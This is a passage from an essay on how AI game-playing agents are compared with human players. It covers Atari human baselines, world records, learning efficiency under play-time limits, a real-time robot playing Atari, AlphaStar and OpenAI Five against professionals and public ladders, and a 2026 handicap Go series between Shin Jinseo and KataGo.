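*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* reports that no agent had reached an average of 80% on the world-record scale. LBC came closest, with 76.67%. The games in which LBC beats the record pull its average up, so it may not get three-quarters of the way to the record in a typical game.

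Recent work with general models has moved away from both baselines. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested models that take images and text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 20 Atari games that paused while the models chose their moves. It compared the models with random play and with agents trained for each game. The trained agents came first on 14 of the 16 games for which they were available. The paper included no human baseline, and the tester's scores would not have been comparable because each run lasts 30 seconds.

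Fu and colleagues chose a fixed 30 seconds partly because game-over rules had made the scores depend on the prompt. When they told Gemini 2.5 Flash that avoiding bombs in Phoenix was its top priority, its average score rose from 177.9 to 195.4. A more cautious model could score higher simply by playing for longer, but they wanted to measure how well a model controls the game.

### What a world record measures

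World records, unlike the tester's scores, show what people can achieve. On Video Pinball the record is 89,218,328 points, about 5,000 times the tester's score, so an agent that beats the tester there may still be playing very badly.

A human record is the best of many attempts by many specialists, while an agent's score is usually an average. SABER, for example, averages 100 consecutive episodes. An agent could beat the record in its best episode and still score below 100%, so this part of the comparison favours the humans.

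The choice of time limit can favour either the human or the agent. Players set many of the records in sessions lasting several hours, so an agent stopped after 30 minutes may have no chance of matching them. Without a limit, an agent has the advantage of not tiring. The Asteroids record is 10,506,650 points, and a player who scored at the tester's rate without ever losing would need up to 18 hours to reach it. Rainbow-IQN was still playing Asteroids, Atlantis and Defender after 100 hours. These are three of the four games on which it beat the record, so those results are evidence of endurance at least as much as of skill.

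Seven of the records that Toromanoff and colleagues list are either 999,999 or 1,000,000, which looks like the point where the game's score counter ran out. The emulator has the same problem on Asterix, where it subtracts a million points when the agent reaches a million. An agent that plays almost perfectly can therefore end up with a lower score than a weaker one.

Records also have to be verified. Toromanoff and colleagues used records from Twin Galaxies, which began as an arcade in Iowa in 1981. It now holds more than 200,000 verified records, according to a company history in *Twin Galaxies celebrates 45th anniversary adjudicating game competitions* (Takahashi, 2026). Verification can still fail. In 2018 Twin Galaxies removed Todd Rogers's time of 5.51 seconds on the Atari racing game Dragster, which had stood since 1982, after an analysis of the game's code indicated that such a time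 was impossible. For a few games, including Enduro, the record was not a score, so Toromanoff and colleagues had to estimate one from other information, such as the distance travelled.

A world record is the right baseline for claiming that an agent plays better than any human has, provided the time limits match, but it is too high for judging "human level" play, since almost no human would reach it.

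### Eighteen beginners at Pong

Researchers can also recruit their own players. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Compared to Human Performance in Playing Video Games*, Markovska and Šoberl (2022) had 18 students, all beginners, play Pong, a simple version of table tennis, against the game's built-in opponent. The students used a keyboard and had no practice. They played three full games of about 15 minutes each, and the researchers stopped there because the students were getting bored.

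They argued that the final score alone is a poor measure, because when two players lose by the same score, the one who holds out longer has played better. To calculate their rating, they scored each point as +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, divided that by the point's length in time steps, and multiplied the average by 1,000. The game runs at 20 steps a second, so a player who loses every point after five seconds gets −10, and one who holds out for ten seconds gets −5.

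The students lost all 54 games, with an average rating of −8.03. (One rating is printed as positive in the results, but the published average is correct only if it should be negative.) A version of DQN passed this average after about 300,000 steps, or roughly four hours of play. The students were still improving quickly, from an average of −10.1 in their first game to −7.9 in the second and −6.1 in the third, so more practice would have raised the average that DQN had to pass.

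DeepMind's tester, by comparison, beat the same built-in opponent by an average of more than nine points. Two hours of practice, and perhaps a better controller, evidently make a big difference, so calling the tester's scores "beginner" is misleading, at least on Pong.

The study was small and covered only one game, but unlike the tester's scores, it shows how much people differ. The best student averaged −3.1 over three games and the worst −14.9. If Markovska and Šoberl had tested only one student, as DeepMind tested only one professional, their human baseline could have been either of these averages.

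## Learning from the same hours of play

DeepMind's tester practised each Atari game for two hours, while DQN practised for the equivalent of 38 days. Researchers can instead compare how quickly people and machines learn by giving both the same amount of game time. The simulator may run as fast as the computer allows, but the agent has to stop once it has played for that amount of game time. Parallel copies count towards the total, so ten copies that each play for two minutes use up 20 minutes.

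The table converts some common limits, assuming 60 frames a second and one decision every four frames. The last column gives the time the 2012 Atari simulator would take to produce the frames alone, running at its full speed of 100 times real time.

| Equivalent play time | Frames | Decisions | Simulator time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 72,000 | 18,000 | 12 seconds |
| 30 minutes | 108,000 | 27,000 | 18 seconds |
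| 1.85 hours | 400,000 | 100,000 | 67 seconds |
| 100 hours | 21.6 million | 5.4 million | 1 hour |
| 926 hours | 200 million | 50 million | 9.3 hours |

An agent that learns a game in 12 seconds on this simulator has played 20 minutes of game time, so the fair comparison is with a person who has played for 20 minutes.

### Two forecasting questions

Forecasters use limits like these so that AI can't meet a milestone through sheer quantity of practice. In a 2016 survey, machine-learning researchers predicted when AI would reach various milestones. One milestone, listed in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), was to beat human novices on half of Atari games after only 20 minutes of practice and with no prior knowledge of the particular game. The survey included a reminder that DQN beat professional testers on 47% of games but needed hundreds of hours of play.

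Another milestone on the list was beating professional testers on every Atari game, with no limit on practice. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the 2016 respondents gave this a 50% chance by late 2033. Agent57 did it in March 2020, after the equivalent of about 41 years of play on the hardest game. By the paper's count, this and a poker milestone were the only two in the survey met by January 2022, so the 20-minute milestone was still unmet.

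The 20-minute question would be hard to settle even now. Its wording doesn't specify how long the novices have played, and the standard human scores come from DeepMind's tester, who was not a novice but, as AI Impacts' *Atari early* suggests, probably not a top-level player either. To resolve it, someone would have to recruit novices, let them play for a stated time, and run an agent for 18,000 decisions on the same games.

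The forecasting site Metaculus uses a longer limit in its question about when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear. Among other things, the system has to learn Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of ladders, traps and keys in which rewards are rare, and explore all 24 rooms using only the screen and the standard controls. It must do this after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play. That limit is 50 times as long as DeepMind's tester practised, but about a ninth of the play time in the usual 200 million frames.

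The question was still open in mid-2026. The median forecast was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029. But we can learn little about Montezuma's Revenge from these dates, because the same system must also pass a Turing test and do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

A separate Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), cuts the limit to 30 minutes. Its median forecast was once 29 January 2026 but had moved to 29 April 2026 by late 2025. Both dates have now passed. Forecasters had also been optimistic about this game on an older question, *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (Anthony, 2017), where their last estimate was June 2019.

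The 100-hour limit made more sense when game-playing agents started with no knowledge. A large language model may have already read a walkthrough that gives the location of every key, which doesn't count toward the 100 hours. The condition restricts what the system sees while it plays, but doesn't clearly restrict what it learned beforehand.

### People's first fifteen minutes

To find out how quickly people learn Atari games, Tsividis and colleagues recruited 127 players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Each player got one game they had never played: 71 played Frostbite, 18 Venture, 19 Amidar and 19 Stargunner. The researchers told players only that they could use the arrow keys and space bar and should try to work out the rest. Players earned $2 for at least 15 minutes of play, plus up to $2 more depending on their score.

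The comparison agent was Double DQN, a successor to DQN. The researchers deliberately picked two games that people play better than the fully trained agent (Frostbite and Venture) and two that they play worse (Amidar and Stargunner).

| Comparison | Result for the human players |
|---|---|
| Random play | above it within the first minute |
| Double DQN after 46 hours | above it within a few minutes on all four games |
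| Double DQN after 115 hours | above it within a few minutes on all four games |
| Double DQN after 920 hours | above it on Frostbite and Venture |
| DeepMind's tester | reached on three games within 15 minutes, but not on Amidar |

People therefore played better after a few minutes than the agent did after 115 hours. If "a few minutes" means five, they needed less than a thousandth of the experience. The advantage is too large to be an accident of four games, but because of how the games were selected, we can't tell how often people would still be ahead after 920 hours.

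The curves make the human players look somewhat better than they were. Each point shows a player's best score so far, so a curve can never fall, whereas the tester's score is an average over about 20 games. A beginner could therefore "reach" the tester's level with one lucky game without being able to play at that level regularly.

Tsividis and colleagues also call the 46-hour and 115-hour comparisons unfair to the agent because people come to the game with a working visual system, whereas the agent has to learn to see from scratch.

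### What beginners already know

If people learn quickly because of what they already know, they should learn faster when given more knowledge and slower when familiar things are hidden. Tsividis and colleagues tested both predictions on Frostbite, where the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. They gave one group the original instruction manual and showed another a video, 1 minute 26 seconds long, of a fairly good player. A third group played with the animals blurred, so that birds and fish looked like coloured blobs.

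| Condition | Players | Mean score in first game | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 71 | 356 | 167 to 545 |
| Blurred animals | 63 | 417 | 216 to 618 |
| Watched a video | 72 | 1,144 | 683 to 1,605 |
| Read the manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144 to 2,552 |

Players who had neither the manual nor the video needed about five minutes to reach 1,000 points. People given either one passed that score in their first game. A limit on play time therefore also needs a rule about what players may read and watch, especially when the machine is a language model.

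Blurring the animals made no significant difference. The researchers had expected this, because knowing about real birds helps little in a game where a bird can push a person. But the water, the ice floes and the igloo were still easy to recognise, so the players could still use much of what they knew about the scene.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, made versions of one game that each masked a different kind of visual information, such as cues about which things on the screen are objects. When the masking kept people from using some of their prior knowledge, the time they needed to finish rose from 2 minutes to over 20. General assumptions mattered a great deal, in particular that objects are important and that things that look alike behave alike.

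The two experiments removed different kinds of prior knowledge, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. A blurred bird is still an object that moves across the screen, and a player can quickly find out what it does. Learning is much harder when players can't tell which parts of the picture are objects.

The tenfold slowdown explains only part of the gap between people and agents, because the agent in the Atari experiment was behind by a factor of more than a thousand. But adults playing the masked game still knew what a video game was, that pressing keys would probably move something, and that they were supposed to get somewhere. No experiment on adults can remove all of that knowledge, so we can't measure how long a person without it would take.

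### An agent with built-in knowledge

Another way to test the importance of prior knowledge is to give some to a machine. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) programmed EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent) with the assumptions that a game consists of objects of different kinds and that rules govern what happens when objects touch.

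EMPA writes its guess about a game as a short program. It scores possible programs by how well each explains what has happened so far and how plausible it was to begin with, which is Bayes' rule:

P(rules | observations) ∝ P(observations | rules) × P(rules)

EMPA then uses the most probable program as a simulator, tries out sequences of moves in it, and carries out the most promising one. To learn more, it plans ways to bring together kinds of objects whose contact it hasn't yet observed. A random explorer might take thousands of steps to reach a distant key, while EMPA heads for the key because the key's effect is still unknown.

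The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, which were simpler than Atari games but often had very sparse rewards. They measured learning efficiency as

κ = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

where a step is one action. (The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, on which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in September 2026, also counts actions.) In the game Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, so its κ was at least 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. Double DQN won two levels in a million steps. Its κ was 0.4 × 2/1,000,000, or 0.0000008, if we count the whole million, which makes it over 6,000 times less efficient.

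EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and it did better than people on roughly two-thirds of the 90. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Rainbow, which normally learns faster on Atari, did no better than Double DQN on average. People usually finished these games within 1,000 actions, when both DQN-style agents were still choosing actions at random.

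"Within a factor of ten" is a generous standard, because it covers anything from a tenth of human efficiency to ten times human efficiency. EMPA also had advantages that people didn't. It received a list of objects, their positions and their collisions instead of a picture. More importantly, it wrote its guesses in a version of the language that the competition behind these games uses to define them, so the kinds of rules it could consider closely matched the kinds it would meet. The number of possible games was still enormous, at more than 3.6 × 10^37 for just ten kinds of object.

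The result is weak evidence that a machine can learn any new game as fast as a person, but much better evidence about why ordinary agents learn slowly. When the researchers replaced EMPA's exploration with mostly random exploration, EMPA failed badly on games where the player has to do several things in the right order before learning how to win.

### Atari with two hours of practice

Most work on fast learning has used less built-in knowledge and limited the AI to 100,000 decisions, or 1.85 hours of play, on each of 26 games. This benchmark is called Atari 100k, and its human baseline is again the tester's scores. Montezuma's Revenge is not among the 26 games.

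EfficientZero passed the baseline in 2021, with a mean human-normalised score of 194% and a median of 109%. It learned a model of each game and used it to look ahead before choosing a move. In 2023, Schwarzer and colleagues introduced BBF in "Bigger, Better, Faster: Human-level Atari with human-level efficiency". BBF doesn't plan with a model. It uses a larger network than earlier agents of its type and periodically resets part of it, so that what the agent learned early on doesn't keep it from learning more later.

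EfficientZero's median means that it beat the tester on at least half of the games. That is fairly close to the 2016 survey's milestone, though EfficientZero had about five and a half times as much play as the milestone permits, but a more practised opponent.

Progress since then has been slower. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (July 2025) still named EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system, as the best on Atari 100k. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) combined BBF with an ensemble method, which pools the estimates of several networks. On Alien, the average score rose from 1,092 to 1,205, but individual runs varied so much that the gain could easily be luck. The gain on Amidar, from 214 to 292, was more convincing, although a scaled-up BBF without the ensemble reached 257.

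These scores are far below the tester's 7,128 on Alien and 1,720 on Amidar. With random-play scores subtracted, the newer agent reaches 15% of the human baseline on Alien and 16% on Amidar, so an agent can be "human-level" on average and still play some games very poorly.

*NASDAQ* (2026) introduces a learning method of the same name and lists its scores beside those of DreamerV3, an older agent that trains inside a learned model of the game. The percentages below are those scores for the first nine games in alphabetical order, converted with the reference scores in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*.

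| Game | NASDAQ | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | 14% | 13% |
| Amidar | 9% | 5% |
| Assault | 87% | 89% |
| Asterix | 13% | 10% |
| Bank Heist | 3% | 52% |
| Battle Zone | 7% | 52% |
| Boxing | 624% | 683% |
| Breakout | 53% | 29% |
| Chopper Command | 15% | 21% |
| Mean | 92% | 106% |
| Median | 14% | 29% |

DreamerV3's mean on these nine games is above human level, although it beats the tester only at Boxing, where the tester won by an average of just 12 points. The benchmark's other 17 games could change both averages a lot.

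The test conditions also favour the agent. For example, *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) runs Atari 100k without sticky actions, which makes it easier for an agent to succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

### Practice that the clock doesn't count

A more basic objection is that an agent can practice much more than a human in the same amount of game time. Most of these agents store their experience and learn from it repeatedly. If an agent makes eight learning updates per decision, each using 32 stored moments, it will go over each moment 256 times on average by the end. With 1.85 hours of play, that amounts to about 470 hours of replayed experience.

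Agents with a learned model of the game can also practise situations that never happened. Counting only their hours of real play can therefore make them seem to learn faster than they do. The same would be true of a person who learned the rules of chess in two hours of play and then spent ten years playing against themselves in their head.

The analogy is a bit unfair to the agents, which usually alternate between real and imagined play, so the next stretch of real play can correct errors in the model. The chess player who learned the rules in one sitting might have missed an unusual one, such as capturing en passant, and would then practise for a decade without correcting the mistake.

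People also rehearse when they aren't playing. Players who have spent a long time on Tetris sometimes see falling blocks in their dreams, and neuroscientists have found that the brain replays recent experiences during rest and sleep. Hours of play therefore leave out some human practice too, and nobody can count these repetitions, some of which may be unconscious.

I don't think this reply works for the shortest experiments. The players in the 2017 Atari study couldn't sleep on what they had learned, and any rehearsal had to fit into the same 15 minutes as the game. EfficientZero spent about seven hours on four graphics chips learning each game from less than two hours of play. Its speed factor in training was therefore about a quarter, meaning that it learned more slowly than real time, with the game paused while it computed.

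The stronger reply is that people bring years of earlier learning. An adult beginner has spent decades learning to recognise objects and predict how they move, and Atari's designers made the games for people with these skills. EfficientZero began learning each game from random network weights. If its hundreds of hours of rehearsal count as practice, it seems inconsistent not to count the person's earlier learning too.

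Both objections are right, so no single number of hours can make the two learners equal. The best limit depends on the purpose of the comparison. If real experience is expensive or dangerous, as it often is for robots, the hours of actual play matter most, because rehearsal is a cheaper or safer substitute. If the aim is to find out whether a machine learns the way people do, rehearsal has to count, and the study should report the number of learning updates and the computing time as well as the play time.

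### Learning while the game keeps running

Researchers can limit an agent's rehearsal without having to measure it by making the agent learn in real time. John Carmack, who founded the AI company Keen Technologies, argued for this in a talk published as Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025). He said AI researchers had become too comfortable with simulations that pause until the agent moves, and described a robot that uses a camera and a joystick to play on a real Atari console.

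*Physical Atari*, by Javed, Modayil and colleagues, describes a later version of the system that replaces the console with a small computer running the games in an emulator at 60 frames a second. A camera films the screen, a desktop computer chooses an action, and three motors move an ordinary Atari joystick. The delay from picture to joystick movement, excluding the time the neural network needs to choose an action, is about 165 milliseconds, similar to a typical human reaction time.

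The agent learned six games from scratch: Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo. The researchers ran each game four or five times, for five and a half hours per run, at a speed factor of 1. The agent improved on all six games, with similar results from run to run. The runs took about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene.

Because the game never stopped, the agent had to learn in the gaps between actions. Its published settings suggest that it learned from 16 stored moments at every fourth step, so it went over each moment about four times on average, compared with 256 times in the earlier example. A faster computer could fit more learning into those gaps, so real time doesn't make the amount of practice equal, but it does rule out seven hours of study for two hours of play.

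The robot's play is hard to judge in human terms because the agent learns from the screen only whether a reward is positive, negative or zero, and Javed and colleagues report the average reward per step instead of game scores. In Pong, where each point won or lost is worth one, the average over the whole run stayed below zero, so the agent lost more points than it won, counting its earliest attempts. The students who played Pong without practice also lost, but they had only about 45 minutes.

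The agents also had trouble with a change of equipment, which people handle easily. When the researchers moved agents trained for six hours to a second robot and joystick of the same design, performance fell on all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball, apparently because the timing was slightly different. The researchers let the agent continue learning on the new robot in Pong and Kangaroo, and its play improved again in both.

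## Matches against professionals and play on public ladders

When a machine plays Atari alone, researchers can only compare its scores with people's, but in a game with two sides it can play people directly. Researchers have arranged this in two main ways. A staged match consists of a few games against a named opponent, usually a professional, under rules the organisers negotiate beforehand. In ladder play, the machine joins ranked games on a public server under an ordinary account name and meets many opponents of known rating, who don't know they are playing a machine.

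A staged match can attract the world's best players, who prepare for it and try their hardest. But it has few games, and people may play differently because they know they are facing an AI. A Chinese newspaper report on a Go match, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), says that strong players avoid fights with an AI that they might risk against a person, because they are almost certain that an AI that starts a fight has already worked out the continuation. Ladder play mostly removes this effect and supplies many more games, but ladder opponents have less at stake and usually have no chance to study the machine.

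DeepMind tested its Go program AlphaGo both in a staged match and in online play. AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Around New Year 2017, a newer version won 60 fast online games against leading professionals under the names Magister and Master. DeepMind revealed only afterwards that the player was AlphaGo.

### AlphaStar's matches with TLO and MaNa

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight across a map that is mostly hidden from them. Each player picks one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units. On 24 January 2019, DeepMind broadcast games that its program AlphaStar had played the month before against two professionals from Team Liquid. AlphaStar won 5–0 against both Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa).

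All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on a single map. TLO, the first professional opponent, normally played Zerg, so he was playing outside his speciality. MaNa specialised in Protoss and was a much better test.

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, then improved in a league of agents that played each other for 14 days. Each agent accumulated up to 200 years of play. Adjusting to the opponent is a large part of the skill in an ordinary five-game match, but DeepMind used a different agent from the league in every game, so what a professional learned in one game was little help in the next.

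Most of the dispute was about speed. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 277 actions per minute (APM), compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. But professionals repeat many commands that have no effect, and holding down a key can raise their APM into the thousands. AlphaStar wasted far fewer actions, and its APM rose well above 1,000 in battles.

DeepMind had capped AlphaStar's actions per minute (APM) at 600 over five seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over a minute. These limits still allowed bursts. An agent could take 50 actions in five seconds but only 300 in a whole minute, so it could act slowly while building its base and much faster in a fight. It could also take most of the 50 actions in the first second or two.

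AlphaStar also received information about every visible unit on the map at once, while a human player has to move a camera and sees one screen at a time. In one game against MaNa, it used the two advantages together. It attacked from several directions with Stalkers, which can teleport a short distance, and pulled damaged ones out of danger one at a time. MaNa lost even though he had built Immortals, which normally beat Stalkers.

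AlphaStar's bursts of rapid actions make its matches a poor test of strategy. The designers balanced Stalkers against Immortals for the speed and precision of human players, and an agent that can ignore this balance has much less need to scout or plan. One defence of AlphaStar is that the bursts were better StarCraft, because professionals can physically press keys much faster than they do in a real game. They are limited by how quickly they can decide what to do, and faster decisions also separate professionals from amateurs. This is a reasonable point about what the game rewards.

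DeepMind had meanwhile trained a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera and could act only within its current view. MaNa beat it in a live game during the January broadcast. He repeatedly flew a small force into AlphaStar's base, and AlphaStar kept turning its army around to defend. It could have built a single Phoenix, a flying unit that would have shot down the transport, but it sent Oracles, which can't shoot at flying units.

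This one game can't show how much the camera mattered, especially since the new agent had trained for only seven days and MaNa had had a month to think about the earlier defeats. In DeepMind's internal tests, the camera agents were close to the others in strength.

### How much a sweep proves

Even a 5–0 result is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a player has a true chance p of winning each game, and the games are independent. The chance of winning all n games is pⁿ. To find the lowest win rate that is reasonably compatible with a sweep, set this equal to 5% and solve:

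p = 0.05^(1/n)

When a player wins all five games of a match, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its true win rate is 0.05 to the power 0.2, or about 55%. A player with a lower true win rate would sweep five games less than one time in 20. Under the Elo formula, this bound corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(0.549/0.451), or about 34 points, which is a very small edge.

| Result | Lower bound on the win rate | Rating gap at that bound |
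|---|---|---|
| 2–0 | 22% | −216 |
| 3–0 | 37% | −94 |
| 5–0 | 55% | 34 |
| 10–0 | 74% | 183 |
| 20–0 | 86% | 317 |
| 60–0 | 95% | 516 |

The true gap in each case may be much larger than the bound. AlphaStar's 5–0 win over MaNa is compatible with an advantage of either 34 or 1,000 points. Adding the five wins over TLO would raise the bound to 183 points, but only against a hypothetical average of the two players, and TLO was not playing his usual race. Because the agent changed from game to game, the bound applies to the group of agents that DeepMind chose from, and any single agent might have been weaker.

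Closer contests need far more games. If a machine has a 60% chance of winning each game, researchers need about 150 games to have an 80% chance of showing, by the same 95% standard, that it is the better player. No professional is likely to agree to a match that long, but the machine can play that many games on a ladder in a few weeks.

### AlphaStar on the European ladder

In July 2019, StarCraft's publisher, Blizzard, invited players on its European server to opt in to games against AlphaStar. Players who opted in knew they might face it but weren't told which games were against it. The games counted towards their ratings as usual. DeepMind published the results in *Nature* that October.

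The rules were much stricter than in January. AlphaStar had to use a camera, and it played all three races on the maps then in use. DeepMind also replaced the old cap with a limit of 22 actions in any five seconds, which a professional player had approved. That is 264 a minute, only 12% below the old one-minute limit of 300, but the most AlphaStar could do in a five-second burst fell from 50 actions to 22. (One of these actions can count as up to three on the game's own APM display, so the display could still show nearly 800.)

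AlphaStar's final ratings were 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. All three were in Grandmaster, the league for the top 200 players in a region, and above 99.8% of ranked players. DeepMind also entered an early version trained only to imitate human games, which ranked above 84% of players. That version would presumably have lost every game against MaNa, so a match against him could not have measured its strength.

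The ladder result is much better evidence of AlphaStar's general level than the ten wins in January, but it is still imprecise. DeepMind tested the final version in 30 games per race, starting from the rating that an earlier version had earned in 60. Over 30 games against equal opponents, the win rate is uncertain by about 18 percentage points in either direction, or roughly 130 Elo points.

The percentile also doesn't show how AlphaStar would have done against the leading professionals, whose ratings were several hundred points higher. Most opponents played it only once, so they couldn't try what they had learned in a second game. Some players who studied the replays complained that AlphaStar scouted little and rarely changed its army in response to what its opponent was building. A professional with a week to prepare could perhaps have exploited this, but DeepMind's ladder test wasn't designed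 to measure that.

The blinding wasn't perfect either, since some players worked out from replays which accounts were AlphaStar's. But they usually did so after the game, too late to change how they played.

### OpenAI Five against champions and the public

OpenAI tested its Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five, in a staged match and, a few days later, in public. On 13 April 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. By the calculation above, two straight wins are compatible with a true win rate as low as 22%. At that rate, OG would be over 200 Elo points stronger and would still lose both games 5% of the time.

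The match also used a reduced version of Dota 2. Each team normally picks five heroes from a pool that then had 117, and no hero can appear twice. OpenAI limited the pool to 17, which cut the number of possible pairs of teams from about 22 quadrillion to about 4.9 million. It also removed some items that let one player control several units. Professionals spend years learning which heroes work well together and which counter each other. OG could not use most of that knowledge in this match, while OpenAI Five had trained on exactly this version.

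From 18 to 21 April, OpenAI let anyone play OpenAI Five online under similar restrictions. It won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games (99.4%) against 3,193 teams. If the teams are treated as a single opponent, this win rate puts OpenAI Five about 890 Elo points above them. Most of the teams were made up of ordinary players, so adding 890 points to a professional team's rating would not give a valid rating for OpenAI Five.

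The 42 losses are more informative than the percentage. They came against 29 teams, so some teams won more than once, and one reportedly won ten games in a row. If that team's chance of winning each game had been the average of 0.6%, ten straight wins would have been practically impossible, even with thousands of teams trying, so it must have found something that worked. According to players, the successful teams avoided large fights and attacked undefended buildings in several places at once.

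Unlike the StarCraft players, the teams that played OpenAI Five knew their opponent was an AI and could play it again. OpenAI Five did not learn from the games it lost, so a plan that beat it once was likely to keep working. A single win rate hides this because it averages over all opponents, most of whom hadn't found such a plan. Researchers who open a system to the public should report results by team and by attempt as well as the total.

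### Handicaps and time odds

When one side wins every game, more games raise the lower bound on the skill gap but never produce an estimate of its size. The usual solution is to handicap the stronger side until each side wins about half the time. The size of the handicap then measures the gap.

Go has a particularly good handicap system. The weaker player takes Black and puts two or more stones on the board before White's first move. The players can also change the komi, the points White receives for moving second, which is about 7.5 in an even game. A full move at the start is worth around 14 points, so komi allows much finer adjustments than stones do. In an interview in Lantz's *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse describes practising against the Go engine KataGo with a 35-point head start and otherwise normal rules.

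Handicaps can also help show how large a gap is when games without them would be too one-sided. Professionals can challenge FineArt, another strong Go engine, to casual online games in which they start with two stones and both sides have a minute per move. Morse estimates that FineArt wins about 90% of these, so two stones are too few to make the game even for a typical professional. Go players used to say that a top professional would need three stones against God. Without the handicap, FineArt would presumably win nearly every game, and we would know only that it was much better.

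Organisers can search for the right handicap by changing it after every game. Startup Recipe carried an announcement of such a test in Seoul on 14 April 2026, with an AI playing seven games against seven professionals. The handicap would move by one stone after each result, within a range from an even game to nine stones. If the first guess is close, the handicap should soon start moving back and forth around the correct value. If the guess is off by several stones, seven games are barely enough. The opponent also changes each game, so a weak professional can make the AI look stronger than it is.

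Time odds work the same way, except that the stronger side gives up thinking time. Suppose an engine gains 60 Elo points each time its thinking time doubles, and it plays evenly with a champion when it has one-sixteenth of its usual time. Returning to full time takes four doublings, so the engine would then be about 240 points stronger than the champion.

But time odds can't always make a match even. DeepMind rated its 2017 program AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 when it searched ahead and at 3,055 when it played the first choice of its neural network. Even without search, it was rated close to the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion 5–0 in 2015, so a player much weaker than that champion would lose no matter how little time the program had.

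### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked Go professional, had both kinds of help when he won a series 2–1 against KataGo, a leading Go engine, in Seoul. The games took place on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026, and PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* appeared on 5 September.

Shin started every game with two stones, even though 이데일리's *두 점 먼저 놓고도 못 넘은 AI의 벽…신진서, 카타고에 불계패* (2026) called the series a handicap-adjusting match, in which the number of stones would normally change with the results. According to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), the deciding game still used two stones. KataGo received half a point of komi to prevent draws.

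| | Shin Jinseo | KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | two stones, worth about 18 points | half a point of komi |
| Thinking time | five hours, then 30 seconds a move | up to 20 seconds a move |
| During the opponent's turn | free to think | had to stop computing |

Shin had much more time than KataGo. The second game lasted 299 moves and took 4 hours 50 minutes, according to 羊城晚报. KataGo made about 150 of those moves and could have used at most 50 minutes, so Shin used about four hours, or over a minute and a half per move.

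KataGo also has a setting for handicap games, which the organisers had turned off, according to Morse. Its developers trained this mode with games between a version that searched more and one that searched less. The stronger version learned to make bold moves that a weaker opponent probably couldn't refute. Without the setting, KataGo plays as though its opponent were equally strong, and it is less aggressive when it is behind. Morse had some doubts about whether the setting was off, because KataGo's second move of the first game was one that it almost never plays in normal mode.

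That move seems to have unsettled Shin, who played too defensively, then overcompensated by attacking too hard, and resigned after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). He won the second game by 4.5 points after choosing a long opening sequence that filled a corner of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. He had memorised the correct replies, which Morse says came from KataGo itself. Anyone can download the engine, so Shin could study it at home for as long as he liked. He won the third game by 11.5 points in 221 moves (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*).

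PC Gamer was wrong to describe Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo. Shin had already won a game in this series two days earlier, and in 2023 an amateur beat KataGo without a handicap by exploiting a weakness that a rival program had found. Morse says Shin did not exploit any such weakness. Shin's victory was the first time the world's best player had won a serious match against an engine already known to be superhuman. The prize was 250 million won and a luxury car, so Shin had a strong incentive to win.

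If Shin's chance of winning each two-stone game had been only 10%, as it is for typical professionals against FineArt, he would have had a 2.8% chance of winning at least two out of three. His odds were probably better than that. Plausible reasons are that he is stronger than a typical professional, he had hours to think instead of a minute per move, he had prepared, and KataGo wasn't in its handicap mode. The series doesn't show how much each of these mattered. It also doesn't measure his odds precisely, since a 2–1 result is compatible with any true win rate from about 14% to 98%.

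Shin's win in the third game does not show that he could beat KataGo on even terms. He began about 18.5 points ahead and finished 11.5 ahead, so KataGo gained only seven points, roughly the komi in an even game. Morse does not believe this means Shin could have kept the game close with no handicap except playing first without komi. Shin was deliberately giving up points to simplify the position, which works only for a player who is ahead. In an even game, he would have had no lead to give up, and KataGo would have had more chances to start the complicated fights that people usually lose.

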